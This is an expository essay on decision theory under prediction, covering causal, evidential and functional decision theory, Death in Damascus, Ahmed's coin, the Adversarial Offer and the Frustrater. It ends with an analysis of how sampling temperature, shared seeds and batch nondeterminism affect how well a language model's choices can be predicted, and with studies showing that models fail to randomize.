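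If Alice can learn only the odds that Bob's robot will cooperate, the improvement disappears. Suppose simulating costs $2,000 and Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. If he instead sent one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice would simulate it and still lend. He can lower the rate to 100/120, or 83.3%, where lending just breaks even for her. (The paper gives the figure as 83.5%.) Her response is a fill rule with a threshold at 83.3%, and Bob gains by choosing exactly that rate, much as the Newcomb chooser does at one half. But Alice can anticipate this, and she won't pay $2,000 for a simulation that leads to a deal worth nothing to her. Without the threat of simulation, Bob's robot defects, so Alice doesn't lend.

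Learning the odds becomes useful again if Alice has a cautious alternative. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, which makes each of them $10,000 if it cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects. Full trust is better for her than partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% (75/85) of the time. Bob prefers to be fully trusted, so he sets the robot to cooperate at that rate, and Alice expects to make about $5,900 before paying for the simulation. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob usually sends this robot and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. If simulation costs $2,000, the payoffs imply that Bob sends the defector 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time. On average, she makes about $3,400 and he makes about $17,200.

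Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds can't make both players better off if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. It can help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. They also show that deciding whether it helps is NP-hard for games in general, so no known method is fast on every large game.

Both sides sometimes do better when the predictor knows less. In another of their examples, Bob has to keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could foresee the robot's exact choices, she could work out the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. If she can learn only the probabilities of those choices, a randomly generated password keeps his profits safe and they can still cooperate.

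## Deciding whether to pay for a coin against a hostile predictor

A hostile predictor arranges the payoffs so that a chooser loses if he predicts her correctly. A coin toss protects her by making her unpredictable, and it may be worth a large part of what she has at stake. A coin adds little in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards people he correctly expects to take one box.

### Death in Damascus

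Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the best-known example in 1978. Solomon (2025) retells it in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*. Death keeps an appointment book with the time and place of everyone's death, and the book is never wrong. A woman meets him in the market at Damascus. He is surprised to see her there and tells her he has an appointment with her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He wrote the entry weeks ago, and she will die only if she is in the city he wrote down.

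Levinstein and Soares add some numbers. Her life is worth $1,000 to her and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. If q is her probability that Death will be in Damascus, CDT values her options as follows:

Staying: 1,000 × (1 − q)

Fleeing: 1,000 × q − 1

If Death is a perfect predictor, then whichever city she settles on, the other looks better. When she is 90% sure that she will stay, q = 0.9, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. If she becomes sure that she will flee, q falls to 0, so staying is worth $1,000 and fleeing −$1.

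A follower of EDT doesn't have this problem. She expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the fare.

CDT can be unstable even if Death is an imperfect predictor. If he is right with probability R whichever city she chooses, and she is sure she will stay, then q = R and fleeing looks better once R exceeds 0.5005. This is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem because the fare is a thousandth of the value of her life, just as K is a thousandth of M. If travel is free, then for any R above one half, whichever choice she is sure she will make looks worse than the other.

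### Ratifiable acts and equilibria

An act is ratifiable if, by CDT's standards, it is still best once the chooser is sure she will perform it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem and one-boxing isn't. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells distinguish two rules that philosophers have based on this idea. The strict rule forbids every act that isn't ratifiable, so it would forbid both staying and fleeing. The weaker rule allows such acts only when no ratifiable act is available.

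Spencer and Wells reject the weaker rule because of an example from Brian Skyrms. A chooser picks one of three shells, J, K and L, and a reliable predictor has already put money under them. If he expected her to choose J, he put $1 under J and nothing under the others. If he expected K, he put $9 under K and $10 under L. If he expected L, he put $9 under L and $10 under K. If she were sure of choosing K, she would prefer L, and vice versa, so only J is ratifiable. The weaker rule therefore requires her to take $1 when either of the other shells would very probably give her $9.

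When no single act is ratifiable, defenders of CDT often turn to a model of deliberation that Skyrms developed. As Solomon describes it, the chooser calculates the expected utility of each act and becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform the better one. She then updates her probabilities for where Death will be and calculates again, repeating the process until she reaches an equilibrium, where nothing changes.

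In Levinstein and Soares's version of Death in Damascus, suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that she will stay, and shifts this by ten percentage points at a time towards whichever option looks better. After four rounds she is at 50%, where staying is worth $500 and fleeing $499, so she moves back towards staying. With smaller steps she settles at 50.05%, where both options are worth $499.50.

Philosophers disagree about what she should do at that point. Harper thought she should follow the mixed strategy that matches her final probabilities, which means staying where she is with probability 0.5005. James Joyce allows her to go to either city, using any method to break the tie. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells her only what to believe at the end of her deliberation and leaves open which act is rational.

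On all three accounts, she ends up believing she has about an even chance of survival. If travel is free, she puts it at exactly one half, whether Death's accuracy is 0.6 or 0.99. But if he can foresee how she will break the tie, her real chance is only 1 − R. Harper avoided this by assuming that Death can foresee the odds she adopts but not the outcome of the chance device. Levinstein and Soares assume instead that Death can predict any coin she flips in her head, however random it seems to her. A follower of CDT then always dies, and almost half the time she first pays $1 for the journey.

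### What an unpredictable coin is worth

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed added a coin to the story. Travel between the cities is free, and for a small fee a merchant will toss a fair coin to decide where the chooser goes. Death can foresee whether she will accept the offer but not how the coin will land.

If she picks a city herself, she survives with probability 1 − R. If she uses the coin, she survives with probability 1/2. A follower of EDT will therefore pay any fee up to

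(R − 1/2) × the value of her life.

| Death's accuracy (R) | EDT's value for picking a city | EDT's value for a free toss | Most a follower of EDT would pay | Most a follower of CDT would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $500 | $10 | $0 |
| 0.75 | $250 | $500 | $250 | $0 |
| 0.99 | $10 | $500 | $490 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |

A follower of CDT refuses to pay any fee for the toss. She values going to Aleppo at $1,000 × q and staying at $1,000 × (1 − q). These values add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more, while the toss is worth $500 minus the fee. Even if the toss were free, she would be indifferent to it when q is exactly one half and would prefer one of the cities otherwise.

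This is an instance of a general result in standard decision theory. The value of letting a coin choose between two acts is a weighted average of the acts' values, so it can't be higher than the value of the better act. A chooser therefore never gains by mixing, although she loses nothing if the acts are equally good.

The result assumes that the probabilities of the states of the world are the same whether she picks an act herself or lets the coin pick it. A predictor who can foresee her decisions but not the coin breaks this assumption, if the relevant probabilities are conditional on what she does. If she goes to Aleppo because she decided to, she will find Death there with probability R. If she goes because the coin landed heads, the probability is only 1/2. The coin therefore gives her a better chance of survival than the average of the two direct choices, each of which gives her 1 −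 R. A follower of CDT keeps the assumption because she can't influence where Death has already decided to go.

The coin's value also depends on how unpredictable it is. If Death can foresee the result with accuracy c, EDT's maximum fee falls to (R − c) times the value of her life. Even if he can't foresee the result, the coin should be fair. If he knows that it has a 70% chance of sending her to Aleppo and foresees that she will use it, he can wait there and be right 70% of the time.

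### Can Death foresee the choice but not the coin?

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends CDT against Ahmed's example. Lu accepts the calculation but asks why anyone would pay for something she can do for free. If a follower of CDT can reason herself into becoming a chance device, as Harper suggested, she doesn't need the merchant. She could also flip the coin she was going to pay him with. This is a good reply if Death can't foresee the result when she randomizes. But then CDT and EDT no longer disagree, since Death is right about her only half the time, and a follower of EDT who can randomize for free wouldn't pay for the coin either.

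Lu wonders how Death could predict a chooser who can't randomize for herself. Her deliberation ends in a tie, and even she doesn't know how she will break it. Lu considers two explanations of Death's success. Death might have fitted a statistical model to the chooser's past behavior, but she has never been in this situation before, so Lu doubts that it is much of a guide. Or Death might simulate her reasoning, but the simulation would reach the same tie and stop there.

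Neither objection rules out the modest accuracy that Ahmed's argument needs. A follower of EDT pays something for the coin at any R above one half, and a far from perfect statistical model could reach that accuracy. A simulation can also include whatever breaks the tie, as well as the chooser's reasons. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give the example of an agent who breaks ties alphabetically. They also point out that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict exactly what it will do. So a chooser may be unable to foresee her own choice even though someone else can.

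Lu also suspects that people want to buy the coin because they confuse two situations, and illustrates them with penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that will randomize the direction of her shot but leave her with a small scar. One goalkeeper watches her movements as she runs up. She should use the gadget against him, because it stops him from getting the information he needs. The other decides which way to dive when she steps onto the field, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks she shouldn't use the gadget against him, since his decision is already fixed. In Lu's view, Death is like this second goalkeeper.

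The comparison makes CDT's reasoning clear, but people who would buy the coin needn't be confused. If the second goalkeeper saves 99% of the shots whose direction kickers choose themselves, but only half of the randomized ones, a kicker who wants to avoid the scar scores once in a hundred attempts. Lu concedes that followers of CDT would do badly in Ahmed's problem if it is possible and they can't randomize for themselves, but answers that Death has put them in a bad situation and that rationality only requires them to do as well as they can in it.

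Wolfgang Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He separates four cases, according to whether Death can foresee the coin and whether he can foresee how an undecided chooser will break the tie. If a life is worth $1,000 and Death is otherwise perfect, his figures for average payoffs become:

| Can Death foresee the coin? | Can Death foresee the tie-break? | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
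|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $500 | $500 minus the fee |
| Yes | No | $500 | $0 |
| No | Yes | $0 | $500 minus the fee |
| Yes | Yes | $0 | $0 |

By this count, CDT does better than EDT in two of the four cases and worse in only one. But the two cases in its favor assume that a follower of EDT doesn't use the unpredictable tie-break. If she could choose to let the tie-break decide, she would, because it gives her an even chance of survival without paying.

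Ahmed's example is the case in the third row, where Schwarz doubts that CDT leads to a payoff of $0. In Skyrms's model, the chooser compares the value of each act with the value of her present state of indecision. Normally, that value is the average of the values of the acts she is undecided between. But if Death can foresee how she will break the tie, remaining undecided between the cities means certain death, so each city and the coin look better. Indecision is therefore not an equilibrium. Neither is deciding on a city, since the other city then looks better. And if she is sure that she will use the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better because it saves the fee.

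CDT then has no equilibrium. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He imagines that the chooser will lose both her arms if she uses the coin. If she is confident that she will use it, Death's location no longer depends on any prediction of where she will end up, so going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with her arms intact. A follower of EDT would still choose the coin if losing her arms is less bad than losing half the value of her life. Schwarz suggests that decision theory might have no answer in such cases, or that it might need an extra rule for choosing among states that aren't equilibria. If the rule is to pick the state whose value, judged from within that state, is highest, she should use the coin, which is the verdict Ahmed wanted, though it would come from an addition to CDT.

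### Levinstein and Soares's answer

A follower of FDT buys the coin if Death's prediction depends on her decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "Damascus" or "Aleppo", Death's model of it outputs the same city, and she dies. If it outputs "buy the coin", Death can only guess where she will go. At Levinstein and Soares's price of $1, buying the coin is worth $499 to her, and choosing either city is worth nothing.

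If Death models her procedure only with probability s, and otherwise picks a city at random, she survives with probability (1 − s)/2 by going straight to a city. The coin raises this to 1/2, so she should pay up to s/2 times the value of her life. EDT gives the same maximum fee, because his accuracy is (1 + s)/2. But if he relied entirely on some trait that doesn't depend on her procedure, FDT would recommend paying nothing, however accurate he was.

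Levinstein and Soares count a surprisingly wide range of predictions as depending on the agent's decision procedure. They say that even if Death just looked up her location in a reliable appointment book, his choice would still depend on what her procedure yields. But they also say that a Newcomb prediction based only on eye color doesn't depend on the procedure, even if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. FDT's advice about the book should therefore depend on how its entries came to be accurate.

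Levinstein and Soares offer another example against CDT in which nobody has to randomize. The chooser can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there she will get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
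| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than either of the other two acts, so CDT never recommends it. But a perfect predictor will meet the chooser wherever she goes, and she gets something only if she goes to Olympus. EDT and FDT therefore recommend the climb. Here a defender of CDT can reply that she should use a free tie-break instead only if Death can't predict it. In that case, choosing between the cities at random is worth $500 on average, the same as the climb.

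### The Adversarial Offer

Followers of CDT can reply to Ahmed that Death put the chooser in a terrible position she did nothing to invite. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore designed a problem in which the chooser can walk away at no loss. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday he put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. His predictions are right with probability 0.75, and she has no way to randomize that he can't foresee.

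If she buys a box, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. On average she gets back $0.75, so she loses $0.25. EDT and FDT both recommend buying nothing.

To apply CDT, let p1 and p2 be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy box 1 or box 2, and let p0 be her probability that he predicted she would buy neither. Box 1 is full if he predicted box 2 or neither, so the chance that it is full is p0 + p2. For box 2, the chance is p0 + p1. These add up to

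2p0 + p1 + p2 = 1 + p0,

which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore have a chance of one half or more of being full, and buying that box has an expected gain of at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

CDT recommends buying a box, however accurate the seller's predictions are. If the seller predicts correctly with probability R, the buyer makes 3 × (1 − R) − 1 dollars on average, which is a loss when R exceeds 2/3.

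| Seller's accuracy (R) | Gain she expects under CDT | Average result of buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At least $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.6 | At least $0.50 | $0.20 |
| 0.667 | At least $0.50 | $0 |
| 0.75 | At least $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 0.9 | At least $0.50 | −$0.70 |
| 1 | At least $0.50 | −$1.00 |

A less accurate seller can still make money by offering a smaller prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above one half is enough if the prize is only slightly more than $2. For example, with an accuracy of R = 0.6 and a prize of $2.20, the buyer expects to gain at least $0.10 but loses $0.12 on average. They argue that most people are at least this predictable, and mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost.

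Defenders of CDT usually reply to the argument from average winnings that the richer choosers had better opportunities. That reply doesn't work here, because every chooser can keep her money by declining. Once she has paid, she will agree with the seller that her box is worth only $0.75.

### Randomizing against the seller

Suppose the buyer does have a fair coin that the seller can't foresee, and he fills the boxes as before. If he predicted that she would buy a particular box, the other contains $3, and the coin picks the full one half the time. She gains $0.50 on average instead of losing $0.25. (If he predicted that she would buy nothing, both boxes are full and she gains $2.)

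This doesn't rescue CDT, because a follower of CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin. She might toss it when the boxes seem equally good, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT also lets her break the tie alphabetically, which the seller could foresee. And if box 1 always contains an extra cent, the boxes may never seem equally good.

A stricter version of CDT that accepts only ratifiable choices would require the coin. Neither box is a ratifiable choice, since a buyer who is sure of taking one will expect the other to be full. Declining isn't ratifiable either, because someone who is sure of declining will expect both boxes to be full. The only ratifiable policy is to take each box with probability one half.

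But the seller can respond to randomizing too, by leaving both boxes empty if he predicts that she will toss a coin. Tossing it is then no longer ratifiable, because if she were sure she would toss it, she would rather keep her dollar. She now has no ratifiable option. However, ordinary CDT might now protect her. If she thinks he probably expects a coin toss, she will think both boxes are probably empty, and she won't buy.

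Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two ways around this. The seller could raise the prize to make up for her doubts. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that both boxes are empty, one of the boxes has at least a 20% chance of being full, and she will buy it for a prize above $5. The seller then profits only if his accuracy is above 0.8. Or he could watch her and remove the money if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause her to lose, so under CDT she should not toss it. She chooses a box directly, as in the original problem.

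### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. After making his prediction, the seller lets the buyer pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer. She could keep all her money by refusing to pay on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday. But a buyer who follows CDT knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday she treats that purchase like any other future event and expects it to lose her $0.25, so she pays the $0.20.

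Monday's payment is attractive because of Tuesday's decision. A follower of EDT would also pay on Monday if she knew she would switch to CDT overnight. *Frustration and Delay* describes a related problem in which a chooser can take one of two boxes now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose between them five minutes later. A follower of CDT turns down the $1,000, though she can foresee that she will end up exactly that much poorer.

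Followers of EDT also pay to keep their future selves from making certain choices, as Wells showed with the fee for not looking in the opaque box. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this kind of inconsistency over time isn't always a fault. Someone who looks into the box learns something that gives her a reason to see the choice differently. But between Monday and Tuesday, the prediction has already been made and the buyer learns nothing new about it. They think this makes CDT's inconsistency much worse, although they urge caution about judging a theory by a series of decisions, which isn't an issue for the single offer.

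One way to revise CDT is to have the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever plan she would have committed herself to on Monday. This saves her the $0.20, but she will still lose money if she faces the offer with no earlier chance to commit. Another way is to let her use several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. She then declines the offer but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this approach promising enough to list alongside giving up two-boxing. However, she must abandon the principle of always maximizing expected utility by a single set of probabilities.

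### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells think two-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem, but they too have a counterexample to CDT. A chooser can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor called the Frustrater expected her to take one of the boxes, he left it empty and put $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

Since the boxes always contain $100 in total, CDT's values for them add up to $100, and at least one is worth $50 or more. So CDT never recommends the envelope. But someone who takes a box will usually find it empty. If the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and his errors are evenly divided between the other two options, a box is worth

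0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50

on average. Spencer and Wells therefore think that she ought to take the envelope. They assume that she can't randomize, or that the Frustrater would punish her for it. This matters, because an unpredictable toss between the boxes would be worth exactly $50, whatever he had predicted.

They mention a similar everyday problem. A commuter can go home by either of two highways or by ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which changes from day to day. If other commuters think as she does, the highway she picks will probably be the slow one. The ferry corresponds to the envelope.

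In another of their examples, she can pay to make herself less predictable without using a coin. She presses a white button or a black one and gets $100 if the predictor expected her to press the other, plus $5 if she uses her right hand. The predictor has scanned only half her brain, so he is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses but only 50% of the time about left-handed ones. Using her right hand is worth 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 on average, and using her left is worth $50. Using her left hand is like buying a fair coin for $5. CDT forbids it because, whichever button she presses, she would have received $5 more by using her right hand.

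Spencer and Wells explain why they judge these problems differently from Newcomb's. A two-boxer can be sure that she will take both boxes and also that doing so is best by CDT's standards. In the Frustrater's problem, once she is sure which option she will take, she can see that another is better. They conclude that CDT should guide her choice only when some option would still look best after she had settled on it. But it may be hard to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope, as Borchert and Spencer try to show in *Newcomb, Frustrated* by combining the two problems into one.

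### Can risk aversion explain the safe choice?

Solomon suggests that people want the envelope because it is safe. He uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which a risk-averse chooser gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In his example she squares that chance. Suppose she thinks that the Frustrater predicted the envelope with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.25. Box A then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100, so it is worth

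(0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25.

A risk-averse follower of CDT can take the envelope, which is worth $40. If she also deliberates by Skyrms's process, and the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take it.

She can't be certain of taking the envelope, because the Frustrater would then probably have put $50 in each box, and either box would be better than the envelope's $40. So risk aversion makes the envelope a permissible choice but not the only rational one. Solomon thinks defenders of CDT should want no more than this. Anyone who insists on the envelope in every case has to appeal to how badly people who take boxes do on average, and defenders of CDT already reject that kind of argument in Newcomb's problem. Those who consider risk aversion irrational can say that the attraction of the envelope is irrational too.

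The same reply works only partly against the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer squares her chance of winning and gives each box an even chance of being full, a box is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 to her, and she declines. But once she expects to decline, she should expect that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes, so buying looks attractive again. Even if she still gave each box an even chance of being full, a seller who is right more than 75% of the time could tempt her by raising the prize to just over $4.

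It doesn't help at all with Ahmed's coin, as Solomon acknowledges. Picking a city and tossing the coin have the same best and worst outcomes, and someone undecided between the cities gives herself an even chance of survival whether she picks or tosses. Solomon argues that she should therefore be indifferent to a free toss. If Death is in the city she would have picked, the coin cuts her risk of dying from 1 to 1/2, but if he is in the other city, it raises her risk from 0 to 1/2. These possibilities balance for a follower of CDT, but not for a follower of EDT, who thinks that if she picks a city, Death will be there with probability R.

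## Estimating how random a language model's choice is

A language model's sampling temperature limits how accurately anyone can predict its choices without foreseeing its random draws. Take a model whose score for one-boxing is 2 higher than its score for two-boxing. By the temperature formula, it one-boxes with probability p = 0.88 at T = 1. Suppose the predictor has a copy of the model. He could run the copy at temperature zero, where it always gives the likelier answer, and forecast one-boxing every time. He would be right 88% of the time. Or he could run the copy once at the model's own temperature and forecast whatever the copy does. He is then right when both runs one-box or both two-box, which has probability

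p² + (1 − p)² = 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79.

| Temperature | p | Accuracy of a copy run at temperature zero | Accuracy of one sampled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 88% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 73% | 61% |
| Without limit | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The sampled copy does worse because it adds random errors of its own to the ones the predictor can't avoid.

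The model's expected winnings depend on which kind of copy the predictor uses. If the copy runs at temperature zero, the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is likelier, and the model's expected winnings at T = 1 are $1,000,119. If the predictor samples once from the copy, he fills the box with probability p, and the expected winnings are $880,916. For a model that favours two-boxing, with a score gap of −2, the expected winnings are $881 against the temperature-zero copy and about $120,000 against the sampled one. Raising that model's temperature to 2 would increase the $120,000 to about $270,000. Against a sampled copy, then, a high temperature raises the expected winnings of a model that favours two-boxing and lowers those of a model that favours one-boxing.

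### When one sample is evidence about another

If the model knows p, the two samples are independent, like two tosses of a coin whose bias is known. R1 + R2 is then 1, as with any predictor who can't foresee the draw. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing, even though one might expect it to recommend one-boxing by a wide margin with accuracies of 88% and 79%.

The model's own choice becomes evidence about the copy when the model is unsure of p. Suppose that half the models the predictor meets have a score gap of 2 and half have a gap of −2, and that a model doesn't know which kind it is. If it one-boxes at T = 1, it has the positive gap with probability 0.88, so a sampled copy of it one-boxes with probability

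0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79.

If the model two-boxes, the copy one-boxes with probability 0.21. EDT can now use 0.79 as an accuracy, and one-boxing gains about $579,000. If the predictor runs his copies at temperature zero, R is 0.88 and the gain is about $761,000.

More generally, let m be the model's average estimate of p, and let v be the variance of p, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. The copy's chance of one-boxing is higher when the model one-boxes than when it two-boxes, by

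v/(m(1 − m)).

EDT recommends one-boxing if this difference exceeds K/M. In the example above, m is 0.5 and v is 0.145, so the difference is 0.58. If the model assigns probability 1 to the true value of p, v and the difference are both zero.

Neal works out how much a chooser has to know before her own choice stops mattering to EDT. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's prizes. Alice doesn't know what fraction of people like her cooperate, and she represents her uncertainty by a Beta(a, a) distribution. This is roughly what she would believe after watching 2a people choose, half of whom cooperated. If she cooperates, she counts herself as one more cooperator, and her estimate rises from 1/2 to (a + 1)/(2a + 1). If she defects, it falls to a/(2a + 1). The difference is

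1/(2a + 1),

which exceeds 0.001 as long as 2a is below 999. EDT therefore recommends cooperating unless her knowledge is worth about 1,000 observed choices.

The same calculation applies to a model that faces one sampled copy of itself and is unsure of p:

| Observed choices the model's knowledge is worth | Chance that the copy one-boxes if the model does | Chance that the copy one-boxes if the model two-boxes | EDT's gain from one-boxing |
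|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | $332,000 |
| 20 | 0.524 | 0.476 | $46,600 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | $8,900 |
| 998 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $1 |
| 2,000 | 0.5002 | 0.4998 | −$500 |

If the model's knowledge is equivalent to having observed a one-boxings and b two-boxings, the difference is 1/(a + b + 1), which depends only on the total and not on how it is split. With 900 one-boxings and 50 two-boxings, for example, EDT still recommends taking one box, because its expected payoff is about $50 higher.

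The limit depends heavily on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, EDT recommends cooperating only if Alice's knowledge is worth fewer than 1.33 observed choices. A log of two earlier runs would therefore be enough to make EDT agree with CDT in this game, and a log of a thousand would be enough with Newcomb's payoffs. However, the log has to describe the same model in the same situation. Adding the log to the prompt changes the situation, so p may differ from its value in the logged runs.

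### Shared seeds

Two sampled runs needn't be independent. A pseudo-random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running language models that lets the user set a seed for each request, so that an answer can be repeated even above temperature zero. If the predictor's copy uses the same seed as the model and computes the same probabilities, it draws the same tokens, and the predictor is right every time at any temperature.

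A shared seed changes EDT's recommendation even for a model that knows p. Suppose the copy shares the model's seed with probability w and otherwise draws independently. Then

R1 = w + (1 − w)p and R2 = w + (1 − w)(1 − p),

so R1 + R2 − 1 = w. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing if the chance of a shared seed is more than one in a thousand. FDT agrees if one treats the random numbers as an input to the decision procedure, since the copy then runs the same procedure on the same input.

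Neal considers it impossible to predict a human perfectly, but he points out that it would be easy to do so for an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer. The predictor could copy the AI's exact state and run the copy on a faster machine, provided that the AI's surroundings were also artificial and the predictor could copy them too. Neal treats this case as separate from Newcomb's problem, which he takes to be about humans. He isn't sure that the right choice would be the same for an AI as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

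### Why temperature zero isn't always repeatable

A model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where there are no random draws. This can happen because computers round the results of additions, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

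Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. Willison (2025) quotes their main conclusion, that the load on a server keeps changing, which changes how many requests it processes together in a batch. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The computation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but the user doesn't control which batch a request goes into.

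*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt at temperature zero on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer differed from the original from the 58th token on. It didn't change in batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts or in a mixed batch of 128. The test shows that batching can change an answer even at temperature zero, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

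A rounding difference can change the chosen token only if the two highest scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A gap of 2 between the scores for one-boxing and two-boxing is far too large for that. But a model that reasons before it answers may reach a near-tie between two words early in its reasoning, and the choice between them could lead to a different conclusion. A predictor who runs such a model at temperature zero on his own server might therefore mispredict its choice, even though neither his run nor the actual one is deliberately random.

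*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats these differences as shifts in the token probabilities, which can also matter above temperature zero. The shifts have little effect on p in a single draw. With a gap of 2 and T = 1, changing the gap by 0.01 changes p by about 0.001. They can matter more to a predictor who relies on a shared seed, because one changed token may alter everything after it. If rounding changes one draw in 1,000, two runs of 500 tokens with the same seed stay identical with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61.

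Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size removes the problem but runs more slowly. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's version. To repeat a run exactly above temperature zero, a predictor needs both this software and the seed.

### Asking a model to randomize

The examples so far have used a score gap of 2, but real gaps can be much larger. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to choose one of two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In 200 separate calls at T = 1, it gave the likelier option every time. On a range of such requests, the gap between its two highest scores ran from 3.75 to more than 16. To get a 70/30 split from a gap of 14, one would have to set the temperature to

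14/ln(0.7/0.3) = 16.5,

and the highest setting available was 2. At that setting, the less likely answer would still appear only about once in 1,100 draws.

The model had interpreted the request correctly. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, its single answer switched to the other option, and when they asked it to write the whole distribution in one reply, it did so almost perfectly. But it couldn't produce one random choice at a time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

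Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern in eight models. They asked each model to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. The models almost always answered "0" when the stated probability was below one half and "1" when it was above. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 to 2 made essentially no difference.

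Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one correct answer discourages random choices. Jang and colleagues have more direct evidence that training matters, since in three families of models, the versions trained to follow instructions randomized worse than the original versions. For one model whose developers published every stage of its training, the error grew at each of three later stages. Another model was about as good at randomizing after further training on computer code, without instructions, as it was before. Reinforcement learning from human ratings can't be the whole cause, because the error also grew in a model reportedly trained without it. But the original versions didn't randomize reliably either, so instruction training seems to have made an existing weakness worse.

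Models match a target distribution more closely when they produce many choices in one reply. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that some models' samples match it even more closely than a true random sampler's do. Such a close match is suspicious, because random samples should vary. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten choices, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most models gave exactly one "1" in nearly every set, although random choices would often include none, two or three. An opponent who sees the first nine choices in such a set can often work out the tenth.

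### Foster's experiment with a random-number tool

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster (2026) tested newer models and gave them a way to randomize. He ran three models on his own computers (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and also tested three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In one task he told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%, and twelve versions of each prompt with different letters in different orders.

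When the two probabilities were unequal, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter. Claude Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 replies, and Luna in all but six. Letting the models reason made them less random. Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but only 46 of 3,840 after reasoning. Qwen's average error across the nine probabilities doubled, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. None of the three open models matched the stated probabilities when answering immediately, even at temperatures of up to 2.

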